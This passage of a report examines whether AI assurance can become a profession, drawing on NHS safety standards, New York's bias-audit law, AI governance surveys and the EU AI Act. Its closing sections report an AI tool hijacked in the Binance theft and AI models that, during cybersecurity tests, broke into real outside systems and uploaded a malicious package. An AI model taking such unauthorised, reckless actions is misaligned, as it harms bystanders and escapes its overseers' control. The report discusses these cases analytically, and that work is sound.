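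Finally, the officer summarises the evidence in a safety case report, which goes to top management for approval, according to *What is DCB0160?* by the consultancy 8fold Governance. Management could approve the tool for every department, limit it to outpatient clinics or reject it. If management approves the tool, the hospital has to keep monitoring it, and NHS England wants the hospital to collect and analyse data independently of the manufacturer. The hospital must also reassess the risks when the product changes.

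NHS England has tried to stop hospitals from avoiding the standards by calling a launch a pilot. The standards apply to pilots too, and pilots may last no more than four months. NHS England has also set up a registry of suppliers of these tools, where hospitals can find each supplier's evidence without having to chase documents. But suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that the evidence is complete. It doesn't endorse any supplier, so hospitals still need to assess the evidence themselves.

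### What hospitals had on file

The best evidence on whether hospitals do all this comes from Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. In early 2025, they sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital products each used and how many of those had the required safety cases. 178 organisations reported a total of 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it.

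Not all organisations gave details of compliance. Among those that did, 17.3% of deployments had safety cases from both the manufacturer and the deploying organisation, and 70.1% had neither. In the median hospital trust, about a quarter of products were fully covered. Only 13 organisations reported full compliance for everything they used.

The hospitals did about as badly at obtaining the manufacturer's documents as at writing their own. Around three-quarters of the deployments had no manufacturer's safety case on file. Part of the reason is that some hospitals had not asked for one. One said it did not request the document when buying because suppliers "should provide this by default", and it did not record whether they had.

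These figures don't mean that 70% of NHS software is dangerous. A product with a missing document may still have been checked, and the standards cover some fairly harmless administrative software. Many systems also predate the current versions of the standards. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems which have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk.

Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can stay hidden for a long time. In one of their examples, an error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a calculator for the risk of heart disease and stroke, went undiscovered for seven years and affected more than 260,000 people. This is a strong answer because a fault that slightly changes a risk score produces no visible accident. A missing allergy in an AI-written note could stay hidden in the same way.

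The true position may well be worse. Some organisations could not answer because they had no central list of their systems. Others used a narrow definition of what the standards covered, and three trusts counted only three products each. The researchers didn't judge the quality of the safety cases, and they know of hospitals that barely altered a template or adopted another organisation's report. Nobody has shown how many injuries a good safety case prevents.

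Clinical safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. Many do the job on top of clinical work, and Safehand, which has sixteen full-time officers, uses this as a selling point to hospitals. Oskrochi and colleagues want better training, dedicated time and a more professional role. That seems right, but a better-trained officer would still struggle if the hospital's buyers never ask for the manufacturer's log.

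### The law behind the NHS standards

The researchers describe compliance as a legal requirement, but this is slightly too strong. According to NHS England, health bodies must still only "have regard to" the current standards. This means they must consider the standards and presumably need a good reason to depart from them, and forgetting to ask the supplier for a safety case is unlikely to be a good enough reason.

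Parliament has already created stronger powers, which have let new health information standards impose a duty to comply since July 2025 and bind IT suppliers since February 2026. The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 don't use these powers, but NHS England expects future revisions to use them.

That revision is under way. NHS England held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025. All of them wanted the standards to remain mandatory, and they also identified AI as a serious gap and thought the existing means of enforcing compliance were inadequate. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, and NHS England plans to publish a response before finalising the changes.

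Enforcing the standards matters more here than adding new wording about AI. No central body monitors whether hospitals comply with them, whereas examiners regularly visit large American banks. If the NHS adds a chapter on AI and nobody checks whether hospitals follow it, the next survey will probably have much the same results as the last.

### Who can stop a launch, and who gets the documents

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank's risk-control staff had more power on paper than a clinical safety officer has, because they were supposed to be able to restrict a model themselves. Whether they still can now depends on each bank's policies. A clinical safety officer can refuse to support a safety case, but top management makes the decision. Managers who went ahead despite a refusal would find it hard to explain why after an injury.

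Oskrochi and colleagues observe that clinical safety officers often have to challenge senior people during a purchase, and that inexperienced officers find this difficult. The London Whale case suggests that validators at large banks do too. A formal power to stop a launch is worth having, but whoever holds it must be senior and secure enough to use it as a deadline approaches.

The NHS has a better arrangement than banks for getting documents from suppliers. A bank validator asks for whatever evidence the bank thinks it needs, and each supplier can answer in its own way or not at all. A manufacturer that supplies the NHS has its own standard to meet, so its hazard log should exist before any hospital asks for it, in a form the hospital's officer knows how to use. A small hospital can therefore request the same document as a large one without a bank's bargaining power.

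But neither arrangement clearly covers the model developer. The company that sells a note-taking tool often rents the underlying language model, yet DCB0129 requires the seller to write the safety case. If the seller's safety officer can't find out how the developer trained or tested the model, the hospital's officer can't either. The new powers over IT suppliers might eventually help, and the EU's AI Act requires developers themselves to provide some information. Until then, the seller, much like the bank, has to test a model whose inner workings it can't inspect.

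## Roles that did not become professions: bias auditors, licensed software engineers and chief digital officers

New York City has tried to make employers responsible for checking the hiring software they use, roughly as the NHS standards do for organisations that use hospital software. Its Local Law 144 requires employers to publish an independent bias audit of certain tools every year and fines those that don't. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 audit reports from the law's first sixteen months, although the law should have given bias auditors steady work.

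### The audit and the impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people, when an employer uses it to choose among job applicants or staff seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The council passed the law in November 2021, but it took effect only in July 2023, after the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had written three versions of the rules.

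Those rules are strict about independence. They bar anyone who helped to build, sell or use the tool from auditing it, as well as anyone who works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. But they don't require the auditor to have any particular training, certificate or experience.

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median in place of the selection rate. The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, by race and ethnicity,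 and by combinations of them.

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment regulation, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure, though it may be liable under other laws.

The ratio is easy to calculate, but the data is often incomplete. Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. The audit must report how many there were, but it leaves them out of the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far gaps like this could move a result by assigning everyone with missing data to a single group.

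| The 50 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 40 of 100, or 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, and none advanced | 40 of 150, or 27% | 0.53 |
| All women, and all advanced | 90 of 150, or 60% | 1.20 |

The researchers accept that these assumptions are extreme. But 83% of the audits they collected lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for most applicants. Under the extreme assumptions, 70% of the true ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, 28% were below 0.8.

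Deciding what to do about those applicants takes judgement, so a skilled auditor would be worth paying for here. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But an employer can comply without buying much of this judgement. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their own audit firm built to automate the required tests. Wilensky doubted that a profession could rest on work that is so easily programmed.

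### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

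The researchers could not show that any particular employer had broken the law. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it chose not to publish. It might send its notices by email, or have put everything on a page that nobody could find. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

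The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and shops or warehouses may use hiring software differently. Still, other searches also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The law requires a new audit every year for as long as the employer uses the tool, but only 13 of the 25 reports they had from 2023 were followed by another in 2024.

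The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, however, 53% of audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers do publish some unflattering figures, but nobody knows how many they withhold.

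### Why employers bought so few audits

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the rules the city adopted in 2023, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Suppose two companies buy the same ranking software. One gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't need one, even though the software has the same biases. Nobody outside either company can see the weights.

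For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the law between July 2023 and January 2024. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition. For many auditors, the first obstacle was clients who questioned whether an audit was worth the money.

An employer's lawyers might well advise that publishing a bad bias audit is riskier than publishing none, if the city is unlikely to notice that one is missing. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 is evidence for such a lawsuit.

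Employers who did want an audit often lacked the data. Most lease their hiring software, and the vendor holds many of the records an auditor needs. The law places no duty on the vendor, partly because a city has little power over companies based elsewhere. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles, and that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their customers hindered audits. One auditor had to be fairly aggressive with a vendor to get the data. Bank validators have much the same problem with their suppliers.

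When data did arrive, it was sometimes poor. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the law does not allow. One client with no records of sex assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. Gerchick and colleagues also found audits that relied on made-up test data, including applicants' scores from a random number generator.

The rules also let several employers share one audit that pools their data. This saves money and makes sense for a widely used product, but it means fewer audits are needed. Five of the 18 reports that Wright and colleagues collected were duplicates. The 44 reports in the later collection came from 11 identified auditors, or about four each in sixteen months. Unpublished audits would add to that, but most of these firms still seem unlikely to have had enough of this work to employ even one person full time.

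Many bias auditors also sold other services. Groves and colleagues describe four kinds of business under the law: preparing a company for an audit, carrying it out, advising on how to fix the problems, and certifying that someone else's audit was sound. Some firms did several of these, and two interviewees said that advice paid better than the audit, which is at most an annual job. In some early cases, another department of the employer did the audit, although the rules forbid this. Since 2002, US law has barred accountants from selling certain other services to companies they audit, but bias auditors have no comparable rule and no professional body that could expel them.

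The law did lead some employers to stop using these tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it had done so for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others doing the same. This may be good for applicants, but it leaves even less work for auditors.

### The complaints that never arrived

The city relied on complaints to find offenders. By January 2024 it had received none, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Applicants rarely know why an employer rejected them, so few were likely to complain.

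In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department, so other callers might not have got through either. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. All 32 had already published an audit, so the review could not have caught a company that ignored the law altogether.

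Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It refused to look for breaches that nobody had complained about, citing a lack of resources and no evidence of widespread violations. The second reason is weak, because a department that waits for complaints won't find that evidence. Timko and Schmidt's employer sells bias audits and would benefit from tougher enforcement, but the comptroller's figures don't depend on their account.

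The missing condition for bias auditors was therefore enforcement, but more inspectors might not have been enough, since an employer could still leave the scope of the law by giving the tool less weight in its decisions. New York may soon test whether enforcement is enough. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. If the city starts fining employers and the number of published audits barely rises, the law's definition of a covered tool was the bigger problem.

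Since January 2026, Illinois has instead required employers to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions and banned them from using it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The ban doesn't require an auditor, but an employer that expects to pay for discrimination has a reason to test its tools properly. American factories started hiring safety engineers for much the same reason.

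### A licensing exam with 81 candidates

Unlike bias auditors, software engineers had plenty of work, but hardly any of them wanted to take the licensing exam that was offered for a few years.

In American states, a civil engineer normally needs a licence to approve the plans for a bridge. NCEES, the national council of the state licensing boards, writes the licensing exams. It agreed to develop one for software engineers after ten boards sent letters of support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*, and first offered it in 2013. Five sittings attracted 81 candidates in total. In April 2017, only 15 people took it for the first time, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row, and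 in early 2018 it decided to end this one.

One explanation is that the exam was badly designed for its market. Candidates first had to pass a general test of engineering fundamentals, and IEEE-USA InSight notes that many competent software engineers had not studied the subjects it covered. A better entry route would probably have brought in more candidates. But it would not have given software engineers a reason to pay for the exam, because people without a licence could do the same work and employers were happy to hire them. The NCEES official in charge of exams said it is hard to get people to sit an exam in a field that the boards don't regulate.

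The missing condition here was a task reserved for licensed engineers. The law does not have to reserve the task if employers ask for the credential, as they do with the CISSP in information security, but neither the law nor employers required the software licence. The ten letters came from licensing boards, whose enthusiasm for a licence is weak evidence that anyone will hire the people who hold it.

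### The chief digital officer

In the early 2010s many large companies and some governments appointed a chief digital officer to move their sales and services online. The title spread even though no law required it, which suggests imitation, the second of DiMaggio and Powell's mechanisms. Executives worried about online competitors, and appointing someone was a visible response.

A chief digital officer's job was partly to persuade separate teams to work together. A retailer might have one team running its shops, another its website and a third its app, each with its own customer records. Once the teams worked together, the case for a separate executive weakened. In Abbott's terms, older occupations then took over the territory, as many companies gave responsibility for systems back to the chief information officer and responsibility for customers to the head of marketing, or merged two titles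 into one.

Some chief digital officers probably did the job so well that their companies no longer needed them, while others had a senior title but no control over anyone's budget. Counting job titles doesn't distinguish the two groups. In both cases the company had hired someone to complete a change, so the role lacked the lasting problem that a profession needs.

AI assurance is more likely to last than the role of a chief AI officer whose main task is to get the organisation using AI. That task can end, whereas someone has to retest each new version of a model.

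### Signs that AI assurance is on the same path

If AI assurance is developing as bias auditing did, a law will require assessments, but most deployers will say that it doesn't cover them. The regulator will read only the assessments that companies choose to publish. Assessment firms will earn most of their money from advice, and hardly any will report that a system failed. Growth in the number of these firms would be poor evidence against this, because New York had 11 auditors even though they did very little auditing.

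An AI assurance certificate would resemble the software engineering licence if few people sought it, or if many did but it didn't change their work. Job advertisements are better evidence of this than registers of certificate holders, because a privacy lawyer may add a qualification without changing jobs. If employers list a certificate as desirable but hire people without it on the same terms, it isn't reserving work for its holders.

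An organisation's behaviour after its first AI systems are running shows whether the problem lasts. A bank has treated assurance as a project if it pays testers from its assistant's launch budget and moves them to other work six months later, or if it leaves the post empty when the first holder resigns. If the bank replaces that person, and the successor delays the next version of the assistant until the vendor hands over its test results, the role has come closer to being a profession than bias auditing did in New York.

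## Who does this work at AI deployers now

In late 2026 most organisations that use AI have somebody responsible for AI governance, but few have a separate department for it. AI governance is broader than assurance. Besides finding out whether a system works, it includes writing rules for staff who use AI, deciding which projects may go ahead and keeping up with the law. Nearly all the staffing figures are for governance as a whole, so they overstate the number of people who test systems or question suppliers.

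### What "working on AI governance" means

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, surveyed 671 people in 45 countries in spring 2024 for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). It found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, and the share was close to 90% among those that already used AI.

But 30% of organisations that did not yet use AI also said they were working on its governance, so a "yes" could mean very little. The IAPP noticed in its case studies that companies often have a written policy but no employees dedicated to governance until AI becomes central to their plans.

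Privacy departments led the work in 22% of organisations, and legal and compliance departments led it in 22%. IT led in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%. Very few organisations had a stand-alone department for it.

Which department gets this work seems to depend partly on who noticed the problem first. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department spotted the legal risks of advanced AI in 2018 and brought in the IT department. Responsibility moved towards privacy and compliance after a chief technology officer left. IBM gave the work to its privacy office, which it eventually renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. In these companies, the work seems to have gone to the department whose existing work was closest to it, rather than being competed for by different occupations, as Abbott expected.

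Some companies do assurance work without assurance staff. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, lets any employee join a "purple team" that tries to break its AI tools and suggests fixes before the company releases them. This probably finds faults that a small specialist team would miss, because call-centre staff know what customers ask. But volunteers have other jobs, and someone else has to decide whether their findings should delay a release.

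The IAPP concluded that AI governance is best handled by either the privacy department or the ethics and compliance department. Its reason was that 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the EU's AI Act where privacy led the work, and 74% where ethics and compliance did, compared with 36% where IT led. This is weak evidence, because the act had not yet entered into force when the IAPP asked, so nobody could have tested that confidence. The organisations where ethics and compliance led were also larger, averaging about 43,000 employees, compared with 25,000 overall.

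### Plenty of demand and little hiring

Only 10 of the 671 respondents, or 1.5%, expected to need no additional staff for AI governance in the following year. On average, organisations expected to need 9.8 people, although 78% gave a figure between one and ten, so some very large employers must have pulled the average up. But only 8% of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time, according to the IAPP's one-page summary.

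Money probably explains much of the gap. Sixty-four percent of respondents thought their AI governance budget was too small, and 18% thought it was sufficient. In most of the departments that led the work, around two-thirds of budgets were below $100,000. A year later, the *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) found that people who worked only on AI governance earned a median of $151,800. Most of those budgets were too small to cover that salary. If salaries were paid from another department's budget, that suggests existing employees were doing the work.

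Privacy staff have often taken on AI governance. The *Privacy Governance Report 2024* found that 80% of privacy professionals had taken on duties outside privacy, and 68% of those had taken on AI governance, or a little over half of everyone surveyed. Among chief privacy officers, the share was 69%.

Pay may encourage privacy officers to take on AI governance too. Kanthasamy and Jones found that median pay was $169,700 for people who did both kinds of work and $123,000 for those who worked only on privacy. Specialists in AI governance also earned less than people who did both. People who do both may be more senior. But if combining the work itself raises pay, ambitious privacy officers will earn more by adding AI governance to their jobs than by leaving privacy to specialise in it, and it will be harder to recruit people into a separate occupation.

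More recent evidence doesn't suggest that organisations are about to hire the missing people. Privacy teams have shrunk, as ISACA's survey showed. *Digital Risk Report 2026* (LaLonde and Jones, October 2026) described organisations giving governance and compliance a lower priority. For the report, nearly 600 people who work in digital governance chose their three greatest risks from a list of 23, and 77% chose at least one that came from inside their own organisation, a category that includes insufficient budgets. LaLonde and Jones also argue that organisations can no longer manage digital risk as a separate function focused on compliance. They may be right, but this is a striking position for an association that would benefit from a new profession.

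### Every association finds its own members

These figures come from people already in the field. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) draws on just over 600 responses from the IAPP's own members. At least 77% of respondents to the salary survey held an IAPP certificate. An organisation that employs an IAPP member already has someone whose job includes thinking about rules for technology, so the share working on AI governance is probably lower among organisations in general.

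Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, conceded in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". That bias could be more than slight in answers about which department leads. Casovan also said that some privacy staff add AI governance to their existing job, while others spend so much time on it that it becomes a new role and someone else takes over privacy. The second pattern could produce a profession, but the IAPP's published figures don't show how common it is.

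*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports different results from a survey by IANS, which sells security advice, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm. They asked chief information security officers which executive was primarily accountable for AI governance.

| Company's annual revenue | CISOs asked | Accountable: CISO | Accountable: chief information officer | Most common answer |
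|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | CISO |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | Chief information officer |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) |

At the smaller companies, the CISO was accountable in about a quarter of cases, while the IAPP had found security departments leading in only 5% of cases. The surveys are two years apart and asked different questions, but some of the difference surely comes from asking security people instead of privacy people. That can't explain all of it, because the CISOs of the largest companies rarely named themselves as accountable.

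The chief AI officer's lead at the largest companies also rests on few responses. About 16 of the 73 companies (22%) named the chief AI officer, only three more than named the chief information officer. At medium-sized companies, the chief information officer was clearly the most common choice. Giving the chief information officer this work goes further than the arrangement Steve Katz objected to, in which the CISO reports to the chief information officer.

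Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs in each group said that no single executive was accountable. Most of their companies have therefore reached the weakest of the four outcomes set out at the start, a named person who answers for the work. The share of organisations with such a person is probably lower elsewhere, because all of these companies employ a CISO and many smaller organisations do not.

Naming an executive as accountable for an AI system is a weak safeguard if that person cannot stop it. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, security, privacy and similar jobs. Respondents lacked confidence that they could stop an AI system quickly during a security incident, and they were unsure who would be accountable if a system did harm.

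### Eight kinds of work

On 30 September 2026 the IAPP published a classification of AI governance jobs. Casovan, in *AI Governance Skills Framework*, explains that the IAPP collected public job profiles that explicitly called for AI governance work, from several regions and industries, between January and July 2026. It combined them with its own surveys since 2023 and research by other organisations, and derived eight kinds of work: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. It then fitted the job profiles to a template that the EU's cybersecurity agency had used to classify security jobs.

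The IAPP concluded that the work "is not limited to one person or role". Product, legal, engineering and policy teams all do some of it, and many of the job profiles overlap. Casovan warns that when nobody has settled who does what, teams repeat each other's work or pursue conflicting goals. The framework therefore has one part for executives who oversee AI and another for the specialists who support them.

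Assurance has its own category in the framework, but this is weak evidence that employers want assurance specialists. The outside research that the IAPP used came largely from projects about AI assurance, including the UK government's roadmap and the interview study by Groves, Winecoff and Bogen. A framework based on that research would probably have included an assurance category whatever jobs employers were advertising. Casovan doesn't say how many job profiles there were or how many were for assurance, so the framework is evidence that assurance jobs exist, but not that they are common.

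The categories also split up what the UK government would call assurance. Someone who measures how often a bank's assistant misquotes a fee might be in the technical category, while the person who decides whether that error rate is acceptable might be in risk. Neither would need to work with anyone who has "assurance" in their job title. This could make a profession harder to establish, because the people who share the skills would belong to different departments and perhaps different associations.

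On the other hand, selecting job profiles that mention AI governance will miss ordinary jobs with AI work added to them. AdExchanger quotes Casovan as saying that employers have begun asking internal auditors and accountants to review AI systems, which they can do without advertising a new job. The classification may therefore undercount the assurance work that existing professions are absorbing, and that would matter more for the forecast than missing a few advertisements.

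Casovan hopes to map the roles to a European standard for technology skills later, but thinks the job market has to mature first. A law can make organisations fill hundreds of thousands of posts before there is agreement on what the holders should know, as happened with data protection officers.

### Chief AI officers in the US government

The clearest case of a compulsory AI post is in the American government. In March 2024 the White House budget office gave federal agencies 60 days to designate a chief AI officer. Its memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), made this officer responsible for coordinating the agency's use of AI, promoting it and managing its risks. In large agencies the officer had to be a senior executive. An agency could give the title to an existing official with significant expertise in AI,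 such as its chief information officer.

The next administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the post. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) still gives the officer the job of managing risks, but it emphasises adoption. The White House said the officers would now serve as "change agents and AI advocates".

The 2025 memorandum sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it, write an impact assessment and have someone who did not develop the system review that assessment. It must then monitor the system, train its operators and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and they must stop using any high-impact system that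 does not meet the rules.

A chief AI officer's clearest power is to waive a requirement for a particular system, after determining in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. If the officer refuses a waiver, the agency has to fix the system or switch it off. On paper, this gives the officer more power than a data protection officer or a New York CISO has.

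The person who grants the waivers is also in charge of adoption, which creates a conflict of interest. Suppose a chief AI officer has promised to have a system for sorting disability claims running by June, and tests in May show that it often misreads handwritten medical notes. The officer would have to decide whether to grant a waiver to a project on which their own success depends. The Columbia investigators didn't want anyone responsible for the schedule to grant waivers, but the White House gave that power to an official whose job includes speeding up adoption.

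The chief AI officer also has a weaker legal basis than the post it most resembles, the federal security officer. Congress created the security officer by statute in 2002, but the chief AI officer depends on a memorandum that the White House can withdraw or rewrite, as it did after a year. Neither version of the memorandum required a licence or certificate. The post survived a change of president, which is encouraging, but that may be because the new administration found another use for it.

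### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, originally required deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who use AI have sufficient "AI literacy", taking into account their training and what they use the system for. A bank could meet this duty with a course for its call-centre staff. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening the duty. Even the original wording did not require an organisation to employ anyone who can test a system.

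Article 26 requires more, but only of deployers that use "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loan applicants. An assistant that only answers customers' questions about fees would not normally count as high-risk.

| Duty under Article 26 | What it could mean for a bank that uses AI to assess loans |
|---|---|
| Follow the supplier's instructions | Not using a score built for personal loans to assess small businesses |
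| Assign human oversight | Naming loan officers who can overrule the score |
| Control the quality of the input data | Checking that applicants' income records are relevant and current |
| Monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a serious risk | Stopping the scoring if it starts to reject one group of applicants unfairly |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Being able to reconstruct a disputed decision |
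| Tell the people affected | Informing applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide on their loan |

The people who provide human oversight must have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as their employer's support. Laws rarely mention authority. But these people watch a system while it is in use, much as a foreman watches a trench under American safety rules. The article doesn't require a bank to employ someone who can compare 10,000 loan scores, and a loan officer with the authority to overrule one score is not in a position to do that.

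The article does require a deployer that finds a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The provider is the company that put the system on the market under its name. If a software company built the product on a rented model, the report therefore goes to the software company, which has to work out whether the underlying model was at fault. The requirement might still give the model developer better evidence of failures than it gets now.

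Deployers were due to comply with Article 26 from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act that year to postpone the deadline. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Casovan wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* on 2 December 2026 that the approaching deadline was already starting to affect how companies build and use AI. Speakers at the IAPP's conference in Brussels had stopped giving general introductions to the act and were discussing what an assessor will ask to see for each high-risk system.

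If legal requirements drive hiring here as they did for data protection officers, hiring should pick up in 2027. But the GDPR creates the role of data protection officer and protects that person's independence, while Article 26 of the AI Act assigns duties to the organisation and lets it decide who carries them out. A bank can even meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules it already has under financial law, which makes it easier to give the work to the risk department. The AI Act will probably create a lot of assurance work, but it gives organisations little reason to create a separate post for it.

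### Colorado changes its mind

Colorado came closer than any other American state to imposing a general duty on deployers to assess their AI systems. Its 2024 law covered systems that play a large part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Most deployers of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year.

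None of this happened, because the legislature first delayed the law from February to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires deployers to tell people when automated technology is involved in a decision about them, explain unfavourable results and give them a chance to have a human review the decision. It drops the general requirement for a risk programme and yearly assessments.

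Notices and appeals may well help the people affected, and complaints could reveal faults that a test missed, but lawyers and customer service staff can do most of that work. People who expected to earn a living from Colorado's assessments lost that work before it began, so they fared worse than New York's bias auditors.

US federal rules require agencies to appoint an official, and EU rules require deployers to use competent people. Colorado's rules don't require private companies to do either. None of these rules reserves AI assurance for people with a particular qualification, so the fourth outcome, a compulsory role restricted to qualified people, does not yet exist in any of the three jurisdictions.

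### The Binance theft

Citicorp appointed the first CISO after a theft of about $10 million. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). If the size of a loss determined whether it led to a new profession, the Binance theft would be a very strong candidate.

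Futurism reported that Binance's own investigation of the hack described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacking was the only new element and that the attackers could have carried out the other steps without AI.

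An assurance specialist might have helped before the exchange connected the tool to its systems, by listing everything the tool could read or change, trying to redirect it with false instructions, and asking how quickly staff could cut it off. The calendar assistant in Patrick Opet's letter posed the same kind of danger.

But a security team would say, with some justification, that this is already its job. Fake interviews and stolen access are familiar methods, and the obvious response to a theft is to give the CISO more money. Hinton reports that large companies have begun to name heads of AI security. In Abbott's terms, the theft strengthens the claim of an existing occupation. It does little for anyone who wants to check whether a loan model is fair or an assistant gives correct answers, because wrong answers did not cause the losses at Binance.

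It is also too soon to know whether Binance will be the founding incident, since Citicorp did not hire Katz until the year after its theft. Binance will deserve that name if other exchanges and banks respond by creating posts outside the security department with the power to block an AI tool, rather than by buying more security software.

### Break-ins during tests

The other candidates are the break-ins that AI developers disclosed in the summer of 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that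 their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they did.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) describe similar events at Anthropic's competitors Meta and Google.

These cases are more clearly about AI than the Binance theft, because the model did the damage without an attacker directing it. But they are weak founding incidents for a profession at deployers, because they happened in tests of the models and the organisations harmed were bystanders. An assurance team at one of those organisations would have been checking the AI its employer used, not a model that reached it over the internet from someone else's test.

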